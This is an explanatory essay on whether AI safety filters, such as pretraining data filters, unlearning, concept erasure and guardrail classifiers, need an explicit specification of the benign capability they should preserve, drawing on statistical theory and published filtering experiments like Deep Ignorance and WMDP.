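# Must every safety filter carry an explicit model of the capability it aims to preserve?

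## What a safety filter removes and what it is told to keep

A safety filter is any procedure that removes harmful content or knowledge from an AI system, or blocks it from entering or leaving the system. Developers of large language models use these filters mainly to prevent misuse. For example, a model trained on the public literature about viruses can explain a vaccine to a school pupil, but some of the same literature could help someone make a virus spread more easily. The developer wants to remove the model's ability to give that help while keeping its ability to explain vaccines.

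Designers usually describe the harm carefully, because it is the reason for building the filter. They often give a vaguer description of what the filter should preserve, or none. A designer can specify the harm alone, add a general pressure to leave everything else unchanged, or name a particular benign capability and supply data or rules for it. Whether every filter needs that last kind of specification is a practical question, since writing one takes work and the model may lose something useful without it.

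### Four kinds of filter

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In **pretraining data filtering**, a filter discards whatever text it scores as harmful, and the developer trains a model from scratch on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a corpus of some 410 million documents using a list of 6,178 suspicious terms and, in some versions, a small classifier that re-examined whatever the list had caught. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter single tokens, either hiding them from the model or excluding them from its learning, and keep the rest of the page. Filters for biology models can remove whole taxonomic groups. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering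 in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

**Unlearning** starts with a model that has already learned the harmful material. The developer supplies a *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a *retain set*, data used to preserve the model's other behaviour. The procedure then changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Ideally, the resulting model matches one retrained from scratch without the forget set, a standard that *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines formally.

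**Concept erasure** usually edits representations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes from its input on the way to an answer. The method takes these vectors along with labels for the unwanted concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes. It then removes the directions that carry the label, so that a classifier of a given type can no longer recover it from the vectors. Some versions edit the network's weights instead, so that an image generator can no longer draw the concept.

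A **guardrail classifier** is a separate model that scores a request or an answer and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. It does not change the main model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use one classifier for the main model's input and another for its output. The output classifier scores an answer token by token and can stop it partway through.

Whether a filter is applied before or after training affects how easily a developer can correct a mistake. A developer can change a guardrail's threshold in an afternoon. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a bad data filter may be noticed only at the end of a long training run, and the remedy may be to train again.

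### Three levels of specification

Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens but keep school and medical biology. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) divided biological knowledge into three zones: general biology, which should be preserved; expert material such as reverse genetics, the set of methods for reconstructing viruses; and the hazards proper, such as a recipe for smallpox. The biology questions in the benchmark (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) come from the middle zone, because a public test on the hazards themselves would spread them. The researchers expect that a model without the middle-zone knowledge will also lack most of the hazardous knowledge.

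The three levels of specification are cumulative, and for this example the designer's notes would look roughly like this:

| Level | Data filtering | Unlearning | Concept erasure | Guardrail classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-only | A list of pathogen terms | Pathogen papers as the forget set | Passages labelled by whether they concern pathogen enhancement | Rules that list forbidden requests |
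| General preservation term adds | Ordinary web pages, marked harmless | Encyclopedia text as the retain set | A penalty on how far each vector moves | A pool of everyday requests, marked harmless |
| Explicit retain target adds | School and medical biology texts, marked harmless | The same texts in the retain set | Labels for a school-biology task | Rules that list permitted biology questions |

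The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* comes close to a *harm-only specification*. The team started from the forget set that accompanies the WMDP benchmark, which contains 24,453 papers, and had a language model extract technical terms from the portion set aside for training. The filter then discarded every document that contained two or more of those terms. The published sample of the list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the filter might well discard medical texts. But the list also reflects a little information about what to keep, because the team dropped terms that were too common in general-biology papers relative to the dangerous ones.

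A harm-only filter can also be learned. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried training a model on harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and flagging any text that this model predicted much better than the original model did. The designer supplies only harmful text and uses the original model in place of examples of everything else.

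With a *general preservation term* the designer keeps the description of harm and adds resistance to change. CUT, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues proposed (later papers refer to it as RMU), does this with a two-part loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first part pushes the model's internal activations on pathogen papers towards those of a novice in the subject. The second penalises any drift from the original activations on the retain set, and α sets the weight of that penalty. For the retain set, Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. School biology was therefore protected only through what it shares with encyclopedia prose. They conceded that with such a retain set CUT "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain".

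An *explicit retain target* names the knowledge to keep, here school and medical biology, and supplies examples of it. *Deep Ignorance* trained its second-stage classifier on general-biology papers marked harmless as well as dangerous ones marked harmful; the WMDP release has 66,360 such benign papers. Sharma and colleagues used a "constitution", a set of written rules from which a language model generates training examples. It lists harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A version for pathogens might list "enhancing the transmissibility of a virus" as harmful and "explaining how a vaccine produces immunity" as harmless.

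Concept erasure shows the three levels most clearly because each is a line in one optimisation problem. In that problem, x is the representation (centred to have mean zero), z is the concept to remove, y is a task to preserve, and P is the matrix that edits x.

- Harm-only: P · Cov(x, z) = 0. After the edit, nothing in the representation correlates with the concept, and no linear classifier can do better at predicting it than a constant guess.
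- General preservation: among the many matrices that satisfy the first line, choose the one with the smallest average squared change, E‖Px − x‖².
- Explicit retain target: also require P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y), so that the linear relation between representation and task survives exactly.

The first two lines together define *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) added the third in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, arguing that LEACE is "oblivious of the main task". Even a small edit can change the directions a task depends on. The third line requires somebody to provide y.

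The level used varies by field. In concept erasure, the second level is practically part of the definition. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the aim as suppressing a concept while preserving the rest of the representation as far as possible. In unlearning, designers often combine the second and third levels. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds its retain set for the WMDP task from benign academic texts and WikiText.

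### Where harmful and benign material meet

The choice of level matters mainly for an *adjacent capability*, a benign one that shares vocabulary, facts or methods with the harmful one, as school biology does with pathogen enhancement. It matters little for unrelated capabilities. A filter aimed at pathogen papers is unlikely to damage a model's French, even if its designer wrote nothing about French.

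Benign knowledge can be more or less adjacent to what a filter removes. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a test that measures this adjacency, using historical topics in place of dangerous ones. When the topic to forget is the Challenger disaster, the nearest benign questions are about the shuttle's earlier flights. Questions about the shuttle Columbia are further away, followed by those about other accidents and other space missions. Some questions are similar only in wording. One about the depth of the Challenger Deep shares a word with the forget set, and one about Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres shares a sentence pattern.

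A safety filter can make two errors. *Under-removal* leaves harmful knowledge accessible. For example, the model may no longer answer a direct question but still answer a paraphrase or the same question in reverse. *Over-removal* takes out benign content or capability along with the harmful material. A stricter threshold usually reduces under-removal but increases over-removal, though a poorly targeted filter can make both errors at once. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show whether over-removal has occurred.

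Formally, over-removal is any damage outside the forget set, because the retain set is defined as all the remaining data. Nobody can use that definition directly, because the full remainder is often unavailable for reasons of storage, privacy or access, and Peleg and colleagues add that nobody could finish listing what a model should retain. The sample a designer chooses instead therefore largely determines the boundary between what is removed and what is kept. In their words, "the retain set thus defines the effective forget set".

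Three studies treated virology differently when testing what a model had lost. All three used MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, which has an introductory virology section. Li and colleagues counted lower scores on that section as damage and as a reason to improve their method. O'Brien and colleagues left the section out of their test of benign biology because it overlaps too much with the dangerous material. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, included virology in what the model should forget, so they would count its loss as success. The developer in the pathogen example also has to decide whether the filter should keep virology before anyone can say how much it removed by mistake, and the term "medical biology" does not settle the question. Gene therapy, for example, uses engineered viruses to carry genes into patients, and Li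 and colleagues included research on these viruses among the dangerous topics while acknowledging the medical benefit.

No specification helps when a filter must remove and keep the same thing. In the erasure problem above, the first line sends every direction correlated with the concept to zero, and the third keeps every direction correlated with the task. The two lines contradict each other if a direction is correlated with both, so Holstege and colleagues have to assume that no such direction exists. A similar problem arises with text. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies, whose answer could serve education and defence or inform an attacker. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as a pair that data filtering may not be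 able to separate.

### Three places for a retain target

A designer who does decide to name a benign capability can bring it in at three points.

During a filter's training, benign biology papers among a classifier's examples or in an unlearning method's retain set affect what the procedure treats as harmful.

The second is the choice of threshold, or an equivalent setting such as α in unlearning. Chen and colleagues found in their experiments that an over-aggressive CBRN filter did most of its damage in chemistry and biology, so they compared candidate filters by how much harmless science was lost under each one for a given loss of weapons knowledge. Choosing a threshold gives less control than training does, because it only moves the cut along a ranking that the filter has already fixed. If a vaccine review scores as more dangerous than a protocol for enhancing a virus, no threshold will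 keep the review and discard the protocol.

The third is the final test, where the developer checks the filtered model on the named capability. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, which they describe as "biologically relevant but benign". A test at this stage changes the filter only if somebody acts on the result.

Real filters differ in where they specify what to keep. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* had benign biology in both its training and its test. But the team describe the classifier's threshold, a very low 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, by the volume it removed (about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training), and say they preferred to filter too much over too little. Chen and colleagues used the same set of science questions to choose between filters and to report the outcome, so those two stages are hard to separate in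 their work. CUT had an explicit target only in its test. It trained against Wikipedia text, and Li and colleagues learned that introductory virology had also been lost when they later tested on the biology sections of MMLU.

The claim that every safety filter must carry an explicit model of the capability it aims to preserve has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, every filter needs an explicit retain target in its training, because harmful examples and a general pressure against change cannot place the boundary well enough (a claim that is partly statistical). A single filter that spared the adjacent capabilities without such a target would refute the strong form, provided that somebody had tested those capabilities and not just general ones. In the weak form, every filter needs an explicit retain target somewhere, even if only in the final test. The weak form is harder to refute,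 because the designer of the counterexample would have to justify leaving every adjacent capability unnamed and untested, presumably by showing that the harm has no adjacent capabilities worth preserving.

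## Whether examples of harm are enough to draw the boundary

A designer can train a filter on harmful examples alone. Whether the filter's boundary is in the right place is partly a statistical question. The central result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933.

### The comparison behind every threshold

Suppose a filter reads an item x, such as a document or a request, and either flags it or lets it pass. Write p_harm(x) for how likely x is among harmful items and p_benign(x) for how likely it is among benign ones. The designer accepts a certain false-positive rate (the share of benign items that the filter flags), say 5%, and wants to catch as much harm as possible within it. According to the lemma, the best filter computes

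p_harm(x) / p_benign(x)

and flags every item whose ratio exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that the false-positive rate comes out at 5%. No other filter with that false-positive rate catches more.

In the proof, flagging an item x adds p_benign(x) to the false-positive rate and p_harm(x) to the share of harm caught. A designer with a fixed limit on false positives therefore catches the most harm by flagging items in descending order of p_harm(x)/p_benign(x) until reaching the limit. The same ratio is best for a designer who fixes the share of harm to be caught and wants as few false positives as possible.

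A designer who builds a filter without benign examples still makes an implicit assumption about how benign text is distributed. If the filter flags items wherever p_harm(x) is high, it follows the ratio rule with the denominator, p_benign(x), held constant, as if benign text were spread evenly over all possible text. More generally, any set of items a filter flags would be the best choice for some benign distribution, and the designer has in effect assumed that distribution.

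Strictly, the lemma covers filters that accept or reject items. It applies to unlearning and concept erasure only by analogy, but choosing the erasure with the smallest average change also assumes that every direction in the representation is equally worth keeping.

### A threshold that looks fine on average

Suppose a filter gives each text a score s for how dangerous it looks. Within each kind of text, scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean is 3 for harmful text, 0 for everyday text and 2 for adjacent benign science.

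The designer wants to catch 95% of harmful text. In a normal distribution with variance 1, 95% of values lie above the mean minus 1.645, so the threshold is 3 − 1.645 = 1.355. About 8.8% of everyday text and about 74% of adjacent science score above that threshold.

If adjacent science makes up 1% of benign text, the average false-positive rate is 0.99 × 8.8% + 0.01 × 74%, or about 9.5%. A developer who checks the filter on a random sample of benign text would see a rate only slightly above the 8.8% for text with no adjacent science, and could not tell from it that the filter discards about three-quarters of the adjacent science.

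The average false-positive rate also depends on who is using the system. In a biology department where half the benign requests are adjacent, the same threshold has a rate of about 41%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) studies such changes, but a designer still has to notice that the benign requests have changed.

Raising the threshold to 3.355 would reduce the share of adjacent science that the filter flags to 8.8%, but the filter would then catch only about 36% of harmful text.

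### Learning from one class

The example so far assumed the designer had seen some everyday text. A designer who has only harmful text would usually use *one-class classification*, which finds the region where the known examples are concentrated and treats everything outside it as harmless. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines that region as the smallest one that holds a chosen share of the distribution.

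The smallest region that holds 95% of the harmful scores above runs from 1.04 to 4.96. A filter that flags this region catches the required share of harm, but it also flags 15% of everyday text and 83% of adjacent science. Worse, it passes any text that scores above 4.96, because such text is not typical of the harmful examples. Even treating higher scores as more suspicious requires knowing that benign text scores lower.

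*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) traces this weakness to the hidden denominator. One-class methods are optimal if the unseen class is uniform over the region the known class occupies, but they "can perform arbitrarily poorly" if the unseen class is far from uniform and overlaps heavily with the known class. Adjacent science meets both of these conditions because it is concentrated close to the harm.

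A designer can replace the uniform assumption with a better one. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed that one-class detection is equivalent to ordinary classification against a reference distribution, which is implicitly uniform in many popular algorithms. The reference distribution and the cut-off together determine the boundary. They recommend choosing the reference distribution deliberately where there is reason to, which for a safety filter would mean using real benign text.

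A filter can also learn from benign examples alone. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It maps each prompt into a space that represents meaning and flags any whose position is unusual relative to the safe prompts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful items in OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, one version flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the conventional classifier DuoGuard flagged 75.2%. The safe prompts in the test came from the same collections as those in training, so the 2.0% figure mostly describes performance on everyday text. On OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, the better version had a reported rate of 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for the conventional classifier Llama Guard 3.

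The method did about as well as guessing on pairs of answers that people had marked as preferred and rejected, which often differed by a phrase or a single word. So did every other method that Ganguly and colleagues tried. A filter that learns from benign examples still depends on which examples are chosen, because science close to the harmful topics will look unusual if the examples leave it out.

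### A feature that adjacent text makes useful

So far the filter has used one score, s, and the harmful and adjacent distributions overlap so much on it that no threshold works well. Real text has many other features. Suppose a second score, t, measures signs of teaching or clinical purpose, such as exam questions and patient outcomes. It is independent of s and also has variance 1. Its mean is 4 in adjacent science and 0 in both harmful and everyday text.

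A filter trained on harmful and everyday text will ignore the score t, because t has the same distribution in both and cancels out of the Neyman–Pearson ratio. However much everyday text the designer adds, the threshold stays at 1.355 and the filter still flags 74% of adjacent science.

Once the designer adds adjacent science to the benign examples, t no longer cancels. A simple rule is to flag a text only if s is above about 1.34 and t is below 3. Each filter in this table catches 95% of harmful text:

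| Training examples | Everyday text flagged | Adjacent science flagged | Average, with 1% adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only (one-class) | 23% | 3% | 23% |
| Harmful and everyday | 8.8% | 74% | 9.4% |
| Harmful, everyday and adjacent | 9.0% | 12% | 9.0% |

The adjacent examples cut the loss of science from 74% to 12%, with almost no added loss of everyday text. The average improves by less than half a percentage point, so a developer who watched only the average might well conclude that collecting the examples was a waste of time.

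The one-class filter in the first row passes nearly all of the science, though it was trained on none of it, because it passes whatever is unusual for harmful text, and a high t is unusual. It would therefore also pass a dangerous protocol written up as an exam question, so the row is not the counterexample it appears to be. Harmful examples alone cannot show whether a text with an unusual t is benign or a new variety of harm. The filter also flags almost a quarter of everyday text.

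### When nobody has to describe the benign side

The lemma proves that a filter assumes some benign distribution, but it doesn't imply that anyone has to write that distribution out or label even one benign example. Unsorted text is often enough.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier on examples of one class (the "positives", here harmful texts) and a mixed collection with no labels. Elkan and Noto (2008) used it in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* to extend a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. They wrote that if someone asks a biologist for proteins that are not involved in this, the only answer is "all other proteins". A designer asked to list everything a pathogen filter should keep is in much the same position.

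Their solution is to train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones. They assume that the labelled items are a random draw from all the positives, so that every positive has the same chance c of carrying a label. In that case

P(harmful | x) = P(labelled | x) / c.

Dividing by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, so the classifier orders texts exactly as one trained on full labels would.

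Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar result directly from the Neyman–Pearson ratio. If a share π of the unlabelled text is benign, then

p_unlabelled(x) / p_harm(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_benign(x) / p_harm(x).

The left side increases with the ratio the designer wants, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. The designer does not need to know π, as long as it is above zero. Chen and colleagues trained their weapons filter on harmful documents alone. It relies on roughly this comparison, with the original model used in place of unlabelled text.

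This is a serious argument against the strong form of the claim. If the unlabelled text already contains school biology and vaccine reviews, the filter can learn to use t even if nobody has named either kind of text.

A simpler argument is that some harms are distinctive. If harmful text in the example had a mean score of 6, a threshold of 4.355 would catch 95% of it and flag only 0.9% of adjacent science, without using adjacent examples or a second feature. Harmful requests can also be more distinctive than they look. Ganguly and colleagues tested attacks disguised as a student's questions, and their guardrail caught 95% of them while flagging 4.4% of safe prompts. If those safe prompts came from the general collections, as in the paper's usual procedure, the test doesn't measure how often the guardrail would flag a real chemistry student's questions.

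### Where unlabelled text falls short

Unlabelled text has to contain enough of the adjacent material, which can mean a lot of it. In the two-score example, the filter with the lowest average false-positive rate flags about 16% of adjacent science when that science is 1% of the benign text. When it is one text in 100,000, the filter with the lowest average rate flags about 60%. Sparing the science lets a little harmful text through, and the filter has to make up for that by flagging more everyday text. For a very rare subject, doing this lowers the average false-positive rate only where the evidence from t is overwhelming. A designer who values the subject more than its frequency suggests has to give it extra weight, which requires specifying which texts belong to it.

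The labelled examples may also be unrepresentative. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that people often label the positives that are easiest to obtain or most obvious. A filter trained on flagrant harm will probably underrate subtle harm. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes weaker assumptions under which learning can still work. For example, if a positive's chance of being labelled depends only on how much it resembles negatives, and falls as that resemblance grows, a model can still correctly rank examples by how likely they are to be positive.

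Another common assumption, *smoothness*, is that similar items usually belong to the same class. Many methods in the survey use it to pick out "reliable negatives", unlabelled items far from every labelled positive, to train on. This is close to the worst possible selection for a safety filter, because it leaves adjacent science, which is by definition near the harmful examples, out of the benign training set.

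Easily collected safe examples have the same defect. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied monitors that watch AI agents for unsafe actions. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. The researchers tried to identify the false ones using the unlabelled alarms and 40 verified-safe records per setting. But the monitor had passed those verified-safe records, so they were poor examples of the safe records it had rejected. The team designed their method around this mismatch and beat eight existing methods, but theirs ranked a false alarm above a genuine one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

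Measuring the filter's performance is also harder. Bekker and Davis note that, under the random-labelling assumption, a designer can estimate what share of harmful text a filter catches but not what share of the flagged text is harmful. The second estimate requires knowing how much of the unlabelled text is harmful. The data alone can't settle this, because few labels could mean either that harm is rare or that most of it went unlabelled. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* gives a correction for designers who know the proportions. But the corrected figure is still an average over all benign text, so to find the 74% in the worked example, somebody has to pick out the adjacent science and count how much of it the filter flags.

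## Removing documents from training data

To filter documents out of a training set, a developer first defines what to remove and gathers labelled examples of it. The developer then scores every document in the corpus and chooses a threshold. Finally, the developer trains a model on the remaining documents and compares it with one trained on the full corpus.

### Word lists and the text they removed

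The simplest filter is a list of words. Google researchers used one to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from public web pages, dropping every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. The rule doesn't describe pages worth keeping, so it is about as purely harm-only as any filter used at scale.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the pages that the list had removed into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science or law. According to an automatic dialect classifier, the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a small sample of pages that mentioned the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

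Replacing the list with a trained classifier did not solve the problem. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models on C4 after removing pages that an automatic scorer rated as toxic (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*). The models produced less toxic text but became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar damage from several detoxification methods and traced it to the labelled data, where features of African American English and mentions of minority identities correlate with the toxic label. A classifier trained on such labels will treat those features as signs of harm unless its training data also includes enough harmless text that contains them.

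### Defining the target and gathering examples

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of harm from an existing benchmark, WMDP. They wanted a model that lacked the knowledge tested by its biology questions. They note that real deployments need a carefully drawn boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but they "do not confront this challenge here".

The team built its blocklist from 15,231 of the 24,453 papers in the benchmark's forget set. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted the terms and, in a second pass, checked that each was relevant to biological risk on its own. The limit on terms from general biology was loose. A term stayed on the list if at least 40% of its occurrences were in dangerous papers, so it could appear more often in benign papers than in dangerous ones. The team chose 40% by trying several values on held-out labelled documents, including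 some on benign biology.

The classifier needed more varied examples. Its training set had 198,184 documents, 67,517 marked harmful and 130,667 harmless. Besides general-biology papers, the harmless documents included texts on chemistry, physics, economics and law, as well as WMDP's collection on offensive hacking, which counted as harmless only because the filter targeted pathogens.

Scientific papers alone would not have represented web text well, since it also contains lectures, news articles and exam questions. The team therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite every dangerous paper, and a sample of the general-biology papers, as an article, a lecture and an exam. Including both kinds of text in each format keeps the classifier from treating the exam format itself as a sign that a text is harmless.

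The last group of examples gives the best available estimate of how much the blocklist over-removed. The team asked Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had caught. They told the model to call borderline pages harmful and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID. It still judged about 89% of the pages harmless, according to the published counts, so roughly nine in ten of the blocklist's catches on ordinary web text were probably mistakes.

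### Scoring the corpus and setting the threshold

The blocklist flags any document with two or more of its terms. It removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final phase of training with more academic and instructional text. In a test on about 9,800 dangerous and 12,900 harmless documents, it caught 98% of the dangerous ones, and 58% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. It must therefore have flagged around 53% of the harmless ones. Many of those were biology papers, which are much harder to tell apart from dangerous papers than most web pages are.

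The second-stage classifier splits a long document into chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.0105, adding the classifier reduced the share of annealing documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. With the threshold at 0.5, the share was 2.02%, and the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. Leaving the classifier out would have saved little computation, because building the two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

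Even with the classifier, some of the filter's removals were odd. Random samples of the removed documents include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a news report about how the Omicron variant might affect oil prices, and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". They did not measure those rates on the training corpus because that would have required labelling a very large number of documents.

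### Retraining and comparing

Small changes in accuracy on a multiple-choice test can be misleading, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Chen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's experiment in August 2025, therefore used a relative score:

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than chance. In the experiment, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, or from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points above chance. The score is 5.8/8.7, or 0.67, so filtering removed 33% of the measurable knowledge. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are independent standard errors, the standard error of the 33% reduction is about 5.5 percentage points.

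(For prose and code, where there is no chance level, they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The score there is 2 minus the ratio of perplexity with filtering to perplexity without it, so 1 again means no change.)

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing data. They tested the models on two versions of WMDP that are harder to pass by guessing. One version drops the 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The table gives the average score on the two versions and the score on the whole of MMLU. The results for the lightest filter come from the page for the unfiltered model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The relative scores,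 in brackets, apply the formula above to the published accuracies.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Dangerous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.66% (1.00) | 44.92% (1.00) |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.90% (0.33) | 43.21% (0.91) |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.38% (0.37) | 44.82% (0.99) |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 30.97% (0.41) | 43.16% (0.91) |
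| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.50% (0.38) | 43.91% (0.95) |
| Both, threshold 0.5 | Both, threshold 0.5 | 33.70% (0.59) | 44.13% (0.96) |

The blocklist alone removed about two-thirds of the measurable dangerous knowledge. It also lowered MMLU by 1.71 percentage points, which is 9% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. Adding the classifier in annealing brought MMLU almost back to the unfiltered level and gave up little of the reduction in dangerous knowledge. The lightest filter achieved about 60% of the blocklist's reduction while removing about a ninth as many pretraining documents. Many of the documents the blocklist removed therefore probably contributed little to dangerous knowledge.

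For the developer who wants to keep school and medical biology, the scores on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions are more relevant. O'Brien and colleagues tested the two main filtered models on these questions but published the scores only in a bar chart without numbers. They describe the effects on general capabilities as minor, but explicitly claim no apparent net loss only for "non-bio capabilities". The overall MMLU score would barely reflect a loss on the biology questions, which make up only two of its 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, a fall of ten points in both would lower the average by about 0.35 points.

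Their average over four general benchmarks is also hard to interpret. It rose from 56.05% to 57.88% in the model with the classifier in annealing, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score went from 47.08% to 54.05%. The unfiltered model had scored 63.03% on LAMBADA before annealing, according to EleutherAI. Annealing affected that test more than any filter did, so a partial recovery from it is weak evidence about whether filtering helps.

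### What the comparison cannot separate

The two models that O'Brien and colleagues discuss most, those with the "strong" and "weak" filters, have identical pretraining. The blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents for both, and the classifier made a difference only in the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens. Comparing the two models therefore cannot show how much benign knowledge a classifier would preserve in pretraining.

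The other runs don't settle the question either. Among the models with the classifier in annealing, the one that also had it in pretraining scored lower on MMLU. Before annealing, EleutherAI's models scored 42.80% without a filter, 43.46% with the blocklist and 41.04% with the blocklist and classifier, so the filter that removed less text appears to have done more damage. Most likely, scores vary by a point or two between training runs for reasons unrelated to the filter. In that case, the blocklist's loss of 1.71 points might also be partly or wholly noise. The classifier went with a higher MMLU score in annealing whichever filter the team had used in pretraining, which is mildly reassuring, but that is only two comparisons.

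Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, which makes the comparison fairer but also harder to interpret, because the filtered models repeated some of their data to make up for what was missing. In annealing, the team kept the proportion of scientific text steady by replacing the documents that the weak filter removed with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. The resulting model therefore saw extra science from close to the boundary, and its better MMLU score could come as much from these added documents as from those the classifier kept. This replacement is also a way of using a retain target, and it takes little extra work because the classifier has already sorted the documents.

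Chen and colleagues also kept the amount of data equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. A developer who has already used all the good text available can't do that, so a filter that discards 8% of documents also shrinks their training set. Neither experiment measures the effect of having less data.

O'Brien and his co-authors were surprised that removing so much data mattered so little. In a post about the work, they write that it moved them towards the view that under-filtering is a more common concern than over-filtering. Their results support this view for general capabilities, but are much weaker evidence about adjacent capabilities.

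There are also reasons to accept some over-removal. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the dangerous knowledge by training the filtered models on the dangerous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still did worse on WMDP than the unfiltered model. It may be worth losing some benign biology knowledge to get a filter that is hard to undo, particularly for a model whose weights anyone can download. The filtered models could also answer many questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Attackers could exploit this, but the team points out that a company serving a model through its own interface could give trusted users a database of the missing material. The same arrangement would presumably work for benign biology the filter removed by mistake, if someone noticed it was missing.

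### A classifier that did well on the wrong documents

Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods before choosing a filter. The method that needed the least compute matched the names of harmful substances and other entities in the text. The one that needed the most used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to flag violations of a written constitution. A third method, between these two in compute, used a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text, following Sharma and colleagues' Constitutional Classifiers.

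The team had no labelled documents for ranking the methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce harmless documents, and a version trained only to be helpful answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. The prompted Sonnet had the highest F1 score on this test, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful.

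Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned it with the small model and tried Sonnet as a second step. They then trained language models on the filtered data. The two-step filter did worse than the small model alone, and with it weapons knowledge rose slightly. Adding the list of named entities to the small model made no consistent difference.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones they used for the ranking. They also suspect that the definition of harm is too nuanced to convey in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. If so, a retain target given as examples may work better than the same target described in words. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using examples, because the two classifiers also differed in size and in their role in the pipeline.

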